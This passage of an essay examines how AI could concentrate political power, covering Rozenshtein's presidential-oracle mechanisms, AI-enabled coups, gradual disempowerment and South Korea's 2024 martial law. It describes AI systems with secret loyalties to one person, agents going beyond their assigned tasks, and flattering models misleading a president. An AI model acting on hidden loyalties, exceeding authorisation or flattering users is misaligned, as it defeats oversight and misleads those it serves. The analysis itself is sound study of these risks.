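Governments can entrench themselves with AI too. A security agency wants to keep its budget, its powers and its secrets. Its unusual advantage is that it collects information about people, including the politicians who oversee it. J. Edgar Hoover ran the FBI and its predecessor for 48 years, until he died in 1972, and his files on politicians gave presidents a reason not to dismiss him. An agency that could search millions of messages with a language model could compile such files much more quickly, or find out which of its own employees had been talking to a legislator.

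Ruling parties have a similar interest in staying in office. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined purchases of facial recognition technology by local authorities in China and found that unrest led the authorities to buy more of it, which reduced later unrest. The firms that won the contracts then developed more new software for both the government and private customers. This is some of the best evidence for the state version of the argument because it concerns real purchases and protests. However, it covers one kind of AI in a country where the ruling party already faced no competitive elections, so it shows a party making its position safer rather than avoiding removal by voters.

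Olson's theory suggests why even limited surveillance could be effective. A large group has trouble acting together without leaders who can work out how to get people to contribute. A government that wants to prevent a mass movement can therefore find the few hundred people able to organise one, rather than watch or arrest everyone who might join. This is why the president in the example wants the list.

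### Rivalry between developers

Critics of this position can point out that the leading AI developers' positions don't look very secure. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users compare two anonymous answers, first place went from OpenAI to Anthropic in March 2024, back to OpenAI in April and to Google in August. Cotra's 2026 assessment that the three were within a few months of each other suggests that none has since pulled far ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models by only about three months on average.

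New companies are gaining market share in cloud computing as well. ChannelNews reports that SpaceX/xAI and Anthropic have entered the world's ten largest providers, with 3% and 2% of the market, while Amazon's share has fallen by three percentage points in a year.

Size may also have benefits. Testing a model for dangerous abilities costs about the same whether ten thousand people use it or a billion, so a large developer can afford more tests than a small one. Big banks have the same advantage in complying with costly rules. Fierce competition could also reduce testing, since a company a month behind its rival has a reason to skip a month of it. But a company that can pay for safety won't necessarily do so, and it may see little need to if it feels no pressure from rivals or regulators.

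All this makes it hard to argue that any one developer can dictate terms to its customers. If a supplier raises its prices or refuses a ministry's terms, the ministry can turn to a competitor or, for many tasks, run an open-weight model itself. That weakens the dependence argument more for models than for the computing power they run on. In computing power, Amazon lost three points of market share but Google gained three, and the combined share of the top three providers has fallen by only one point.

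Rivalry has even less effect on political influence. Companies that compete for customers can still want the same law. In Olson's terms, three rivals that would all gain from a liability exemption are a small group with a lot at stake, and the one with the most to gain may pay for the lobbying even if the others contribute nothing. A new market leader every few months might change who pays, but the exemption would still be worth having.

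Rivals oppose each other when a rule would hurt some of them more than others. In Stigler's example, railways lobbied against truckers, and a company that sells access to a closed model might likewise welcome limits on the open-weight models its competitors give away. Competition is therefore likely to produce arguments on both sides of such a rule, but not of one that would cost every developer money.

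Olson also gives a reason to expect AI companies to lose some political fights. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, he observed that individual American industries often won tariffs and tax loopholes because nobody else had organised around those questions. But business as a whole failed to stop progressive taxation and welfare laws, where it faced unions and other large organisations. By this reasoning, AI companies should do well when lawmakers decide how to count a model's computing operations, and worse when they decide whether employers may replace nurses or teachers with software.

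## The case that AI removes the restraint institutions once supplied

The party officials Michels studied could outmanoeuvre their members but still needed them to pay dues and vote. The president in the example still needs an analyst, a lawyer and several other officials. A third group of writers thinks that leaders' need for other people was the main restraint on them, and that AI could end that need. Someone who holds this view can agree with Livermore about how governments have worked until now and still expect his safeguards to fail.

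### What rulers have needed from people

In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) bases the argument on governments' need for people's labour, taxes and consent. Governments keep their monopoly on force through soldiers, police and many bureaucrats, who can withdraw their support. The taxes that pay them come from the work of other people, who must be willing to pay. Ball agrees with the philosopher David Hume that rulers have only opinion to support them.

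Ball thinks AI could leave rulers with little reason to bargain with the public. Autonomous machines could let a state use force without the cooperation of soldiers or police officers. The state could tax income produced by data centres and use software for most of its bureaucratic work. Ball thinks people could then lose their power while still voting, and he borrows Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written rights that nothing enforces.

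Ball leads a team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures, and he wrote the post in August 2026 to introduce its blog, though the views are his own. He earlier helped shape the Trump administration's AI policies, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He told Berruezo (2026), in *Dean Ball (OpenAI): "We should not think about AI as a race"*, that the concentration of power is the primary issue. He wants governments to work out how they could slow AI development, but warned that badly designed powers to do so could become a tyrannical power grab. As an OpenAI employee, Ball has an obvious reason to worry about governments controlling AI companies. But the argument about force and taxes applies to whoever controls the machines, and he also says that no company or oligopoly should control the economy.

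Governments probably wouldn't stop depending on people's labour, taxes and consent at the same time. Kulveit and colleagues note that payments for labour have made up about 60% of US GDP for more than a century, so the US government still depends heavily on workers. But an intelligence agency could replace its analysts, and lose the restraint they supplied, long before taxes on data centres could fund the state.

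### Software that checks or replaces officials

*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes five mechanisms by which AI could concentrate power in the US presidency. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, claims that all five are possible with the AI of 2025 or of the next few years.

| Mechanism | What has limited presidents | What AI could change |
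|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Emergencies were rare and came to an end | Constant AI-enabled attacks justify a permanent emergency |
| Perfect enforcement | Police and prosecutors could pursue only some offences | Software detects every violation and starts a case |
| Information dominance | Government messages took people and time to produce | The government sends each citizen a different message at almost no cost |
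| The national security "black box" | Congress could demand briefings and withhold money | Secret systems that nobody can explain act before Congress hears about them |
| Control of the executive branch | One person can't supervise nearly three million employees | A model of the president's preferences checks or makes officials' decisions |

Perfect enforcement would treat everyone who broke a rule alike, but Rozenshtein objects that Congress wrote harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases. A president could do something worse with AI enforcement software by using it to find everyone's violations and then prosecuting only journalists.

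Rozenshtein treats control of the executive branch as the most dramatic mechanism, because it determines how a president uses all the other powers. American lawyers have argued for two centuries about the "unitary executive", the theory that the president holds all executive power and must therefore be able to direct and dismiss officials. Rozenshtein thinks practical limits on presidential control have mattered more than legal ones. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and find that nothing happened.

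The White House would start by training a model on the president's speeches, executive orders and social media posts. Officials would then have to submit their memos, meeting agendas and recommendations to it for review. Even a president who loves detail has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues, but the model could produce a presidential opinion on wetland permits or the labelling of organic food. To stop it drifting from what the president wanted, staff would show him a sample of its decisions and feed his corrections back in.

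The government has already tried something a little like the first stage of this. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body set up by President Trump, asked federal employees to list what they had done that week. Rozenshtein says the department used AI to judge whether their work was essential, and had used Llama 2, a Meta model, to sort replies to an earlier email. Meta had published the model for anyone to run, so it couldn't refuse the department access. Jack Goldsmith questioned Rozenshtein about this in *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in December 2025, several weeks after the lecture. Rozenshtein was more cautious then, saying he was relying on press reports and didn't know how far the project got.

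Rozenshtein told Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor, that AI could either review officials' decisions or make them. In policy work, career staff would have to clear their decisions with an AI he called an oracle. In individual cases, such as benefit claims and customs charges, the software could decide by itself. He guessed that these cases make up 99% of the executive branch's work by volume. A White House could tune an asylum model to reject nearly every applicant, and the next president could retune it to admit almost all of them.

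Both uses of AI would help the president who wants a list. A reviewing system could report that the agency's lawyer had sent the order for a second opinion, and one that had replaced the analyst would simply run the search.

### Information that reaches the top

A president can't give a precise order without knowing what the agency has. In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer writing in a personal capacity, thinks Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli expects a bigger change from sending information up to one model in the Oval Office than from sending copies of the president's opinions down to every desk.

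DiNapoli imagines a hub that the president talks to, connected to separate AI agents that each draw on their own classified and unclassified data. There might be one agent per department, or one each for briefings, legal analysis and challenging the president's plans. Keeping their data apart would help stop one agent's invented facts from spreading to the rest. He thinks some president will build this because chief executives and the president's subordinates already use AI to make decisions.

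Such a model would weaken the protection that Downs described. If software that lost nothing replaced four of the six officials in the earlier example, 25% of the important facts would reach the top instead of less than 2%. The president could learn about the agency's ten years of travel records without asking the analyst who had kept quiet about them.

Most current restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which DiNapoli says a president needn't follow. But the Fourth Amendment would still limit searches of Americans' private information, and the Presidential Records Act might cover what the president typed and what the model answered. Congress could also refuse to fund the model unless it kept full logs. DiNapoli also worries that a model that tends to flatter its user could create an echo chamber around the president. Officials who bring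 bad news can annoy a president, but they also correct mistakes, which a flattering model would not do.

### The refusal calculation with fewer people

If AI systems that always comply replace eight of the ten officials in the earlier calculation, only two people can refuse. The order's chance of success rises from about 0.35 to 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9).

| Officials left out of ten | Harmful order succeeds (each complies at 0.9) | Harmless order succeeds (each complies at 0.99) |
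|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The table also shows that automation lets harmless orders go through more often, which is why a well-meaning government might automate anyway. A minister who has only ever given harmless orders will notice only the improvement. For two people to restrain a minister as much as ten did, each would have to refuse the harmful order about 41% of the time instead of 10%.

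It also matters which officials AI replaces. Suppose eight of the ten are compliant, each with a 98% chance of carrying out the order, while the lawyer and the analyst each have a 65% chance. With all ten in place, the order succeeds about 36% of the time. Replacing the eight compliant officials raises that only to 42%, but replacing just the lawyer and the analyst raises it to 85%. The number of jobs an agency has automated could therefore be quite a misleading measure of how much restraint it has lost.

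The 0.81 figure is probably too low if the president can choose who stays. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, a US Defense Department system that analyses video, can do work that once took 2,000. An agency that needs only 20 analysts can pick them for loyalty, whereas one that needs 2,000 has to accept most of the qualified people who apply, whatever they think of the president.

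### Seizing power with AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, argues that this kind of automation would also make it easier to take power illegally, because plotters might no longer need soldiers and officials who could refuse. The paper names three risk factors.

An AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders could remove the restraint that staff provide when they refuse orders. If a head of state or chief executive can replace staff with systems that obey that person rather than the law or the institution, nobody is left to object.

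Secret loyalty is another way AI could remove institutional restraint. Somebody with enough access to an AI system's development could make it serve one person while it appeared to serve its users. A government might then automate its army in good faith and find out too late that the army obeyed someone else. Because AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty might also pass to later models. An agency's staff can't protect the agency against a secret loyalty if they can't detect it.

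The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few people inside a company or government might have sole use of systems that are far better than anyone else's at planning, cyberattacks or designing weapons. Courts, legislators and rival companies could be willing to resist and still be outmatched. This danger doesn't depend on automating the civil service, so it could arise earlier than the others.

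A head of government has lawful command of an army but may not understand the AI systems it uses, while the head of an AI company understands the systems but has no army. The three risk factors are most dangerous when one person, or a pair working together, has both command of an army and an understanding of its systems.

### Losing power without a coup

Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control permanently even if nobody tried to take it. They distinguish deliberate ways of steering a society, such as voting and boycotts, from the influence people have because the economy and the state can't run without them. They consider the second kind more important, and easier to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

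The argument begins with ordinary competition. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defences worries about rivals that don't. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. Parents and companies may stop paying to train people for jobs they expect AI to do, which makes it more likely that AI will take those jobs.

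As AI replaces workers, firms that profit from it can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to protect their jobs. The state collects more of its revenue from AI and less from wages, so it has less reason to educate people or listen to them. Politicians would increasingly rely on AI systems to draft laws and explain existing ones, and might make few real decisions themselves. Government might still seem to improve, with less crime and quicker services.

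The best historical comparison in the paper is with rentier states, which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments that don't need to tax their citizens have less need to answer to them, and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. But Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that already work may survive a change in where the money comes from. Oil states also still need human soldiers and police, so they can't be used to show what happens when governments no longer need them.

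Kulveit and colleagues argue that people who see the drift coming might not be able to stop it by voting, because each protection depends on others that are weakening at the same time. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it. Their argument is strongest where competition is fierce and weaker for courts and welfare offices, which face no immediate competition.

### Too strong a state, or too weak a one

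A government that loses the people who restrain it could become oppressive, but AI might instead leave it unable to govern. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) starts from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that liberty is a "narrow corridor" between a despotic state, too strong for society to control, and an absent one, too weak to keep order or protect rights. A country stays in the corridor only while the state and society both keep getting stronger.

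Bullock and colleagues consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of decision, would affect this balance. A state could use it to watch everyone and enforce rules that used to leave room for judgement. In their example, Tesla had to recall driving software that copied human drivers' habit of rolling slowly through empty junctions. Police officers can ignore a person who does this, but regulators can see every case when software does it.

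Private groups would have AGI too, and could use it to hide money, invent false identities or produce more activity than officials could follow. Bullock, Hammond and Krier describe a "legibility arms race", which extends Scott's account of surnames and land registers. A tax office with an excellent model might still fall behind if every taxpayer had one. If people also came to rely on private AI systems for services the state provided badly, they might stop seeing much point in the state.

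Unlike Livermore, they see large benefits in what they call artificial bureaucrats. They point out that the US tax authority audits many poor families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because these simple returns suit its crude software. A more capable system could consider a family's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich. They even list fewer principal-agent problems among the possible gains, since software could faithfully convey the legislature's wishes to the agencies.

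Rozenshtein fears that software could carry out the president's wishes as faithfully as the legislature's. That would make an agency easier for a president to misuse, whereas exact obedience to statutes would make misuse harder. Bullock and colleagues acknowledge this danger, and expect that a very few people will end up making the decisions if leaders can control AGI and nobody deliberately builds in ways for others to contribute.

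### Why large organisations haven't already taken over

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, extended the argument from orders to the size of organisations in *Balance of Power* (December 2025). A large organisation can often use its resources to grow faster than its rivals, so a small lead should become a big one. He thinks two things have usually prevented this. Large organisations become less efficient as they grow (diseconomies of scale), because their members have conflicting interests and spend more time coordinating. Ideas also spread, as employees change jobs and competitors copy products.

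Automation weakens the first of these limits because a company can expand without adding many people to manage. Closed technology reduces the spread of ideas because customers can use a product without being able to inspect or change it. Buterin's point suggests that Downs's finding may not hold permanently. If leaders lose control of a growing organisation mainly because it has more people, an organisation that grows by adding software might not have that problem.

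The evidence so far fits only part of this argument. The narrow gaps between the leading developers, and between closed and open-weight models, suggest that ideas were still spreading in 2025 and 2026, even though the companies kept their best models closed. Showing that both limits had gone would require a long period in which the leader's advantage kept growing.

### Who or what could still refuse

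Automated agencies would still need engineers to maintain the models, operators to run the data centres, and manufacturers to supply chips. If the list order needed three engineers as well as the two remaining officials, and each complied with probability 0.9, its chance of success would fall from 0.81 to 0.59. Engineers may also be harder to replace than the analysts were.

However, these people often wouldn't know what they were helping with. An analyst who searches for journalists' travel records sees the names, but an engineer who keeps the same system running sees only a server working normally, and a chip manufacturer sees only a purchase order. Engineers and suppliers could refuse to serve a president altogether, perhaps after a newspaper had reported the list, but they could rarely stop the list itself. A supplier's refusal would also take time to have an effect, because the chips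 already installed would keep running.

AI systems might refuse, too. If the eight systems were all copies of one model, they would probably all make the same choice and so count as one official, not eight. A model that complied with the harmful order 90% of the time would reduce the chance of success only from 0.81 to 0.73. One that complied 10% of the time would reduce it to 0.08, a much stronger restraint than the original ten people supplied. Designing AI to refuse unlawful orders could in principle supply more restraint than automation removes. But a president who controls the agency's computers might swap the model for a more obedient one, and Meta's experience with Llama suggests that the maker of an open model couldn't prevent this.

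Even without such a design, software doesn't always comply. Ball cites an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks in ways their operators hadn't expected or authorised. Agents like these would limit a leader's control, but they'd be as likely to ignore a court's order as a president's, so they wouldn't do the job of a conscientious official.

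In his conversation with Rozenshtein, Goldsmith was very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. He also asked how a model could learn preferences that a president doesn't consistently have. His example was a US attack on a boat off Venezuela in September 2025, in which the commander ordered a second strike that Trump later said he wouldn't have wanted. Rozenshtein agreed that Trump's preferences were unstable and that AI would help least with such prominent decisions. He expected it to matter more in obscure offices, where nobody now spends much time working out what the president would want.

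Goldsmith also thought a sensible president would still want to delegate. A president might prefer a model trained on the judgement of an expert defence secretary, and that secretary might prefer one trained on somebody more junior. Officials also learn things from arguing with each other that aren't in a president's old speeches. Rozenshtein answered that AI doesn't have to represent a president perfectly, only better than three million employees do. He conceded that a government-wide oracle was unlikely soon, but thought even a 10% increase in a president's power would be serious. That smaller claim is much easier to believe than the lecture's boldest one, and it's enough reason to take the conditional view seriously before anyone builds AGI.

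Courts and legislatures can use AI too. A judge might still wait a year for an agency's documents, but could then use a model to review them all in an afternoon. Automated orders may also leave better evidence than a president's spoken order to an official, because a computer system can record every instruction. For this to work, the law must require the records and someone outside the agency must be able to read them.

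Rozenshtein suggests giving Congress and the courts their own technical experts and creating an AI inspector general with access to classified systems. He isn't very hopeful about these measures, because the president could keep information classified, and legislators who understood the technology might still side with a president of their own party. AI can help a court or legislature read the information it receives, but it can't make the executive release more.

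### Sudden seizure and slow drift

All these authors expect leaders to need fewer people, but they disagree about what happens next. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe particular people deliberately taking power. In Rozenshtein's account, presidents enlarge their power through steps that courts might well accept, "not through a coup, but through code". Kulveit and colleagues think that power might pass, without anyone intending it, to AI systems that no one effectively controls.

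*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which people gradually lose power as AI advances, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI throughout this long process. A coup needs only a brief period in which one group is far enough ahead, but it also requires secrecy and good timing, and someone might expose it. Gradual loss of power could result from thousands of sensible decisions to save money, without any plot for someone to expose.

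The two dangers could also occur in sequence. If an agency had replaced most of its staff with AI only to cut costs, a later president would find it much easier to misuse. The president would not need to purge the lawyers and analysts who might have objected, because they would have left years before.

The disagreement affects what a government should do. If the main danger is a small group with exclusive access to the best systems, giving legislators, courts and rival companies access as well helps. Wider access does much less against drift. Rival companies with equally good models would find it harder to surprise each other, but each would still have a reason to replace its staff before the others did.

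## Whether delay and refusal inside government stop abuses

Replacing officials with software removes a restraint only if officials sometimes stop their superiors. The best-documented recent case comes from South Korea, where courts have spent two years establishing who obeyed an unlawful order, who stalled, and when.

### The night of 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at 22:27. The opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, had cut his budget and kept impeaching his officials, and he accused it of harbouring "anti-state forces". Under the constitution, a president must lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members vote for it, so Yoon had to stop the Assembly from gathering 151 votes.

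*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling* (2025), an English text of the Constitutional Court's verdict on Yoon, describes his orders. He called the national police chief six times, and the police sealed off the Assembly, so some members had to climb over the wall. He told the commander of the army's special forces to break down the doors and drag everybody out. His defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, told the head of military counterintelligence to locate 14 people for possible arrest, including the Speaker and the party leaders. Other troops went to the National Election Commission to inspect its computers without a warrant.

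According to later testimony, the previous defence minister had objected when Yoon raised martial law at a dinner in March 2024. That September, Yoon moved him to another job and replaced him with Kim, whom Yoon had known since high school. Most cabinet ministers reportedly opposed the declaration on the night, but Yoon went ahead.

He hadn't hand-picked the people further down the chain of command. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) identifies several who obstructed him. Colonel Kim Moon-sang, who controlled the airspace over Seoul, refused three times to let helicopters carrying troops cross it, after asking what the flight was for and getting no clear answer. The helicopters arrived about 40 minutes late. At the counterintelligence command, the legal director and all six of her colleagues objected to seizing the election commission's servers. According to a lawmaker's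 account in The Korea Times (2024), some of the soldiers who went to the commission anyway ate instant noodles at a convenience store until the Assembly had voted.

Soldiers broke into the Assembly building through the windows at 00:36. At 01:02 all 190 members present voted to end martial law. The best argument that the colonel's refusals mattered is that if the soldiers had got in 40 minutes earlier, they would have had over an hour to reach the chamber instead of 26 minutes, and fewer members would have been there to vote. But this argument assumes that the soldiers would have used the extra time, and those who got in made little effort to use the 26 minutes they had.

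The colonel only had to follow a procedure that required a reason, without deciding whether martial law was constitutional. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) also attributes the failure partly to vague orders, since field commanders heard instructions like "occupy the National Assembly" with no detail about the use of force. Yoon had told few people in advance, which reduced the risk of a leak but left most of the army not knowing what to do.

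### Officers who half obeyed

It has become harder to say who refused. Kwak Jong-keun, the special forces commander, said three days later that he had defied an order to drag lawmakers out (Bloomberg, *Special Forces Chief in Seoul Defied Order to Drag Out Lawmakers*, 2024). But according to The Korea Times (2024), he stopped his troops only after field commanders told him they couldn't proceed. In September 2026 a court sentenced him to nine years in prison. The judges thought he had played the leading role in sending special forces into the Assembly, although they gave him credit for telling investigators the truth (최, *'계엄軍 지휘부' 모두 실형*, 2026).

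The Diplomat praised Brigadier General Lee Sang-hyun, the head of the 1st Airborne Brigade, for keeping live ammunition away from his soldiers. Lee was sentenced to ten years in prison in August 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-special forces commander sentenced to 12-year prison term for martial law role* (2026).

Colonel Cho Sung-hyun became famous for telling reinforcements not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. The defence ministry gave him a medal in September 2025, and prosecutors charged him with insurrection the following August. They say he had passed on the order to deploy and told troops to bring batons. Segye Ilbo's *서강대교 넘지마라* reports that they also have a recording in which he tells a caller he will continue the operation. His lawyers say he thought the deployment was an unannounced counter-terrorism drill and was deliberately passive. The Asia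 Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* notes that an earlier special prosecutor looked at his conduct and decided not to charge him.

The calculation with ten officials assumes that each one either complies or refuses. Most of these officers did something in between. They sent the soldiers but not the ammunition, or sealed the gates but made no arrests. Half-hearted compliance was enough to spoil this plan because the plan needed speed and a willingness to use force on elected politicians. It would do less to hinder an order for a list of names, since an analyst who runs the search reluctantly still produces the list.

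In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, the Constitutional Court credited the quick vote both to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who did their jobs half-heartedly. The court didn't say how much each contributed, and probably nobody could. Crowds blocked the soldiers in front of live television cameras. Semafor's *South Korea's military resisted martial law attempt* (2024) reports a lawmaker's suggestion that the soldiers went slowly because participants in earlier coups had faced prosecution. South Korean courts had convicted two former presidents in 1996 over the coup of 1979 and the violence that followed. If fear of a similar trial slowed the soldiers in 2024, restraint inside the military resulted from earlier enforcement by the courts outside it.

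Courts have since made the consequences of obedience much clearer. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and in February 2026 a trial court sentenced him to life in prison for leading an insurrection. Regan, Seo and Bae (2026), in *Former South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol handed life sentence*, report that the presiding judge treated sending armed soldiers to parliament as insurrection in itself. The appeal court will rule on 26 January 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026). An appeal court cut his sentence from 30 years to 23 in a separate case over drone flights meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law, The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026) reported on 4 December.

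Korea JoongAng Daily's *Two years after martial law, 75 have been indicted* reports that prosecutors have charged 75 people. In November 2026 the Supreme Court held that the martial law declaration was plainly unconstitutional, but that courts must examine each defendant's intent before convicting anyone of insurrection. An officer in a future crisis can therefore expect judges to ask what he knew and when, which gives him a good reason to object early and in writing. Cho's case may also persuade him that quiet stalling is dangerous, because it can look like obedience to a prosecutor.

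Delay and refusal also helped Yoon. In January 2025 his presidential guards blocked investigators who came to arrest him, and the investigators succeeded only on a second attempt twelve days later. The Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026) lists this use of the guards among the offences behind his seven-year sentence, which is now final.

A much-repeated American example rests on weaker evidence. In August 1974, as Richard Nixon's presidency collapsed over the Watergate scandal, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told military commanders to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. Newspapers carried the story within weeks, and Schlesinger later confirmed the gist. But no written instruction is known, and Nixon isn't known to have given an order that would have tested it. The episode shows that a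 cabinet member was prepared to intervene between the president and the military, with doubtful legal authority, but not whether the commanders would have listened to him.

### Dividing up the work

Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) traces how ordinary German offices carried out the Holocaust. Lawyers defined who counted as a Jew, finance officials handled confiscated property, local administrators ran the ghettos, and railway staff scheduled the deportation trains. The railways billed the security police for the deportees as third-class passengers, with reduced fares for groups and for children under ten.

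Thousands of people could have objected. If each of a thousand officials independently complied with probability 0.99, the chance that all of them would comply is about 4 in 100,000. The murders went ahead, so that kind of calculation is badly wrong for this case.

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that dividing up a task separates each person from its result. An official who never sees a victim can judge his work by whether the timetable was accurate. Each person can also point to a superior who authorised the step and a colleague who took the next one. On this account, a long chain of officials provides very little restraint, because nobody in it feels responsible for the decision.

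Bauman drew on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give another person electric shocks, which were in fact fake. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the highest voltage. When the volunteer only read the questions and somebody else pressed the switch, 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Later researchers have questioned how many volunteers believed the shocks were real, but this doubt affects the comparison less than it affects either figure alone.

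Distance can't be the whole explanation. In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the historian Christopher Browning studied a German police battalion that shot Jewish civilians in Poland at close range. Before the first massacre, its commander offered to excuse men who didn't feel up to it. Only about a dozen of roughly 500 accepted at once, though more dropped out later. The men wouldn't have been killed for refusing. Browning attributed much of their participation to conformity, since anyone who refused left the killing to his comrades.

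Elected governments that weaken democracy are less extreme cases, but the research on them is not very encouraging. *Democratic Backsliding and Public Administration* (2021), edited by Michael Bauer and four others, covers countries including Hungary, Poland, Brazil, Mexico, Venezuela and the United States. The governments used similar methods. They centralised decisions, cut or redirected budgets, replaced staff, rewarded loyalty over expertise and reduced outside scrutiny.

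Governments in Hungary and Poland could replace officials, so they did not have to overcome resistance to each order. Hungary passed a law in 2010 that let ministries dismiss civil servants without giving a reason. The Constitutional Court struck it down the next year, but ministries had already used it. At the start of 2016, Poland abolished competitive recruitment for senior civil service posts and ended the existing managers' contracts unless they received new offers.

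Joana Story, Gabriela Lotta and Gustavo Tavares interviewed federal officials in Brazil under President Jair Bolsonaro for *(Mis)Led by an Outsider* (2023). Officials who stayed under abusive, politically appointed bosses tended to withdraw and keep quiet. Their withdrawal might slow a bad policy, but their silence means nobody warns the public about it. This literature probably makes officials look weaker than they are, since researchers pick countries where democratic backsliding is already under way. There is also little evidence to study when a minister drops an idea because the department would never accept it.

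### Following whoever looks like winning

Political scientist Naunihal Singh studied 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed participants in several Ghanaian coups for *Seizing Power* (2014). He concluded that most officers side with whoever they think will win, because they don't want to lose or to fight other soldiers. Plotters therefore try to make victory look inevitable, for example by seizing the radio station and announcing that they already control the country.

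By Singh's count, coups led by the most senior officers succeeded about two-thirds of the time, while those led from the lowest ranks succeeded less than a third of the time. A general can call a meeting and tell everyone what the others are about to do, whereas a sergeant has to start using force without knowing whether others will join.

This undermines the independence assumption behind the figure of 0.35. If all ten officials comply when the president looks secure, and there's a 0.9 chance that he does, the order has a 0.9 chance of going through, just as it does when they all follow one lawyer's opinion. Adding another hundred officials would make no difference. If they followed the common signal half the time and their own judgement the other half, the order would have about a 0.62 chance of going through.

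But a shared signal can also lead many people to refuse at once. In one version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as volunteers refused to continue, and only 4 of the 40 real volunteers then went on to the highest voltage. In Seoul, troops began leaving the Assembly nine minutes after the vote, more than three hours before Yoon accepted it. Singh's theory would attribute this to officers seeing that the president had lost. Some officers may instead have acted because they recognised the vote as lawful, and their behaviour would look the same either way.

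On this theory, the number of officials who must sign an order matters less for stopping an abuse than what those officials can see each other doing. A lawyer who objects in a closed office changes one decision, but if she objects in front of the whole department, she may also change what other officials expect their colleagues to do.

Madison's remedy of setting ambitious people against each other also has some support from coup research. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin examined security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010. Many rulers keep armed units outside the regular army, such as presidential guards or militarised police. De Bruin found that coups against these rulers were more likely to fail, because the rival force had weapons and a reason to resist. But the rival forces didn't do much to deter attempts. Creating a new one made an attempt more likely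 over the following year, apparently because the army resented it. Resistance by a rival force could also turn a coup into a civil war.

Her research covers attempts to remove a ruler, so a success in her data may mean that a dictator stayed in power. Rival forces give the public no similar protection when the ruler himself seizes power, because he often commands all of them. Yoon's guards are a small example of this.

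### Undoing what somebody has already done

*Veto Players* (2002), by the political scientist George Tsebelis, analyzes what happens when several people must agree to a policy change. For example, policies might lie on a line from 0 to 10, with three veto players who prefer 2, 5 and 8. Each wants policy as close to their own number as possible, and all three must approve any change.

Suppose a policy sits at 5 on a scale, and changing it requires the agreement of three players, who prefer 2, 5 and 8. Somebody, perhaps a president acting by decree, moves it to 7 without their agreement. The players at 2 and 5 want to move it back, but the player at 8 refuses because the policy is now one step from 8 instead of three. The policy stays at 7, even though the three would never have agreed to move it there.

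The same thing happens anywhere between 2 and 8, since every move from there makes one of the players worse off. But if the president moves policy to 10, even the player at 8 would prefer anything between 6 and 10, so the three could agree on 6.5. A president who wants to keep as much as possible should therefore stop at 8, where the most sympathetic veto player has nothing to gain from a bargain.

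In this example, inertia protects whoever acted first. If a leader can act without approval, adding veto players mainly makes it harder for everyone else to respond. People who add veto players to restrain a leader usually assume the leader will ask for approval.

Poland's voters removed the governing party's majority in 2023, and the new government tried to reverse its predecessor's changes to the courts. President Andrzej Duda, an ally of the old government, delayed the main bills by sending them to a constitutional tribunal that the old government had filled with its own appointees. In the United States, both houses of Congress voted in 2019 to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed the resolution, and the House fell well short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

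South Korea's constitution avoids that problem by letting the Assembly end martial law without the president's agreement. A court that can order the old policy restored has a similar effect. Tsebelis's model also leaves out people who object to how a decision was made. A player at 8 who cares about keeping her veto might give up a policy she likes to punish the president for ignoring her. Members of Yoon's own party voted to end martial law.

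### The United States in 2025 and 2026

In Trump's second term, officials received orders that were mostly less extreme than Yoon's, and many were arguably lawful. People disagree about whether the orders were abuses. Trump had campaigned on cutting and controlling the bureaucracy, and his supporters think staff who obstruct him are defying the voters. Officials' attempts to delay or refuse the orders still give some idea of how much obstruction can achieve.

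| What the administration tried | Who or what resisted | Result |
|---|---|---|
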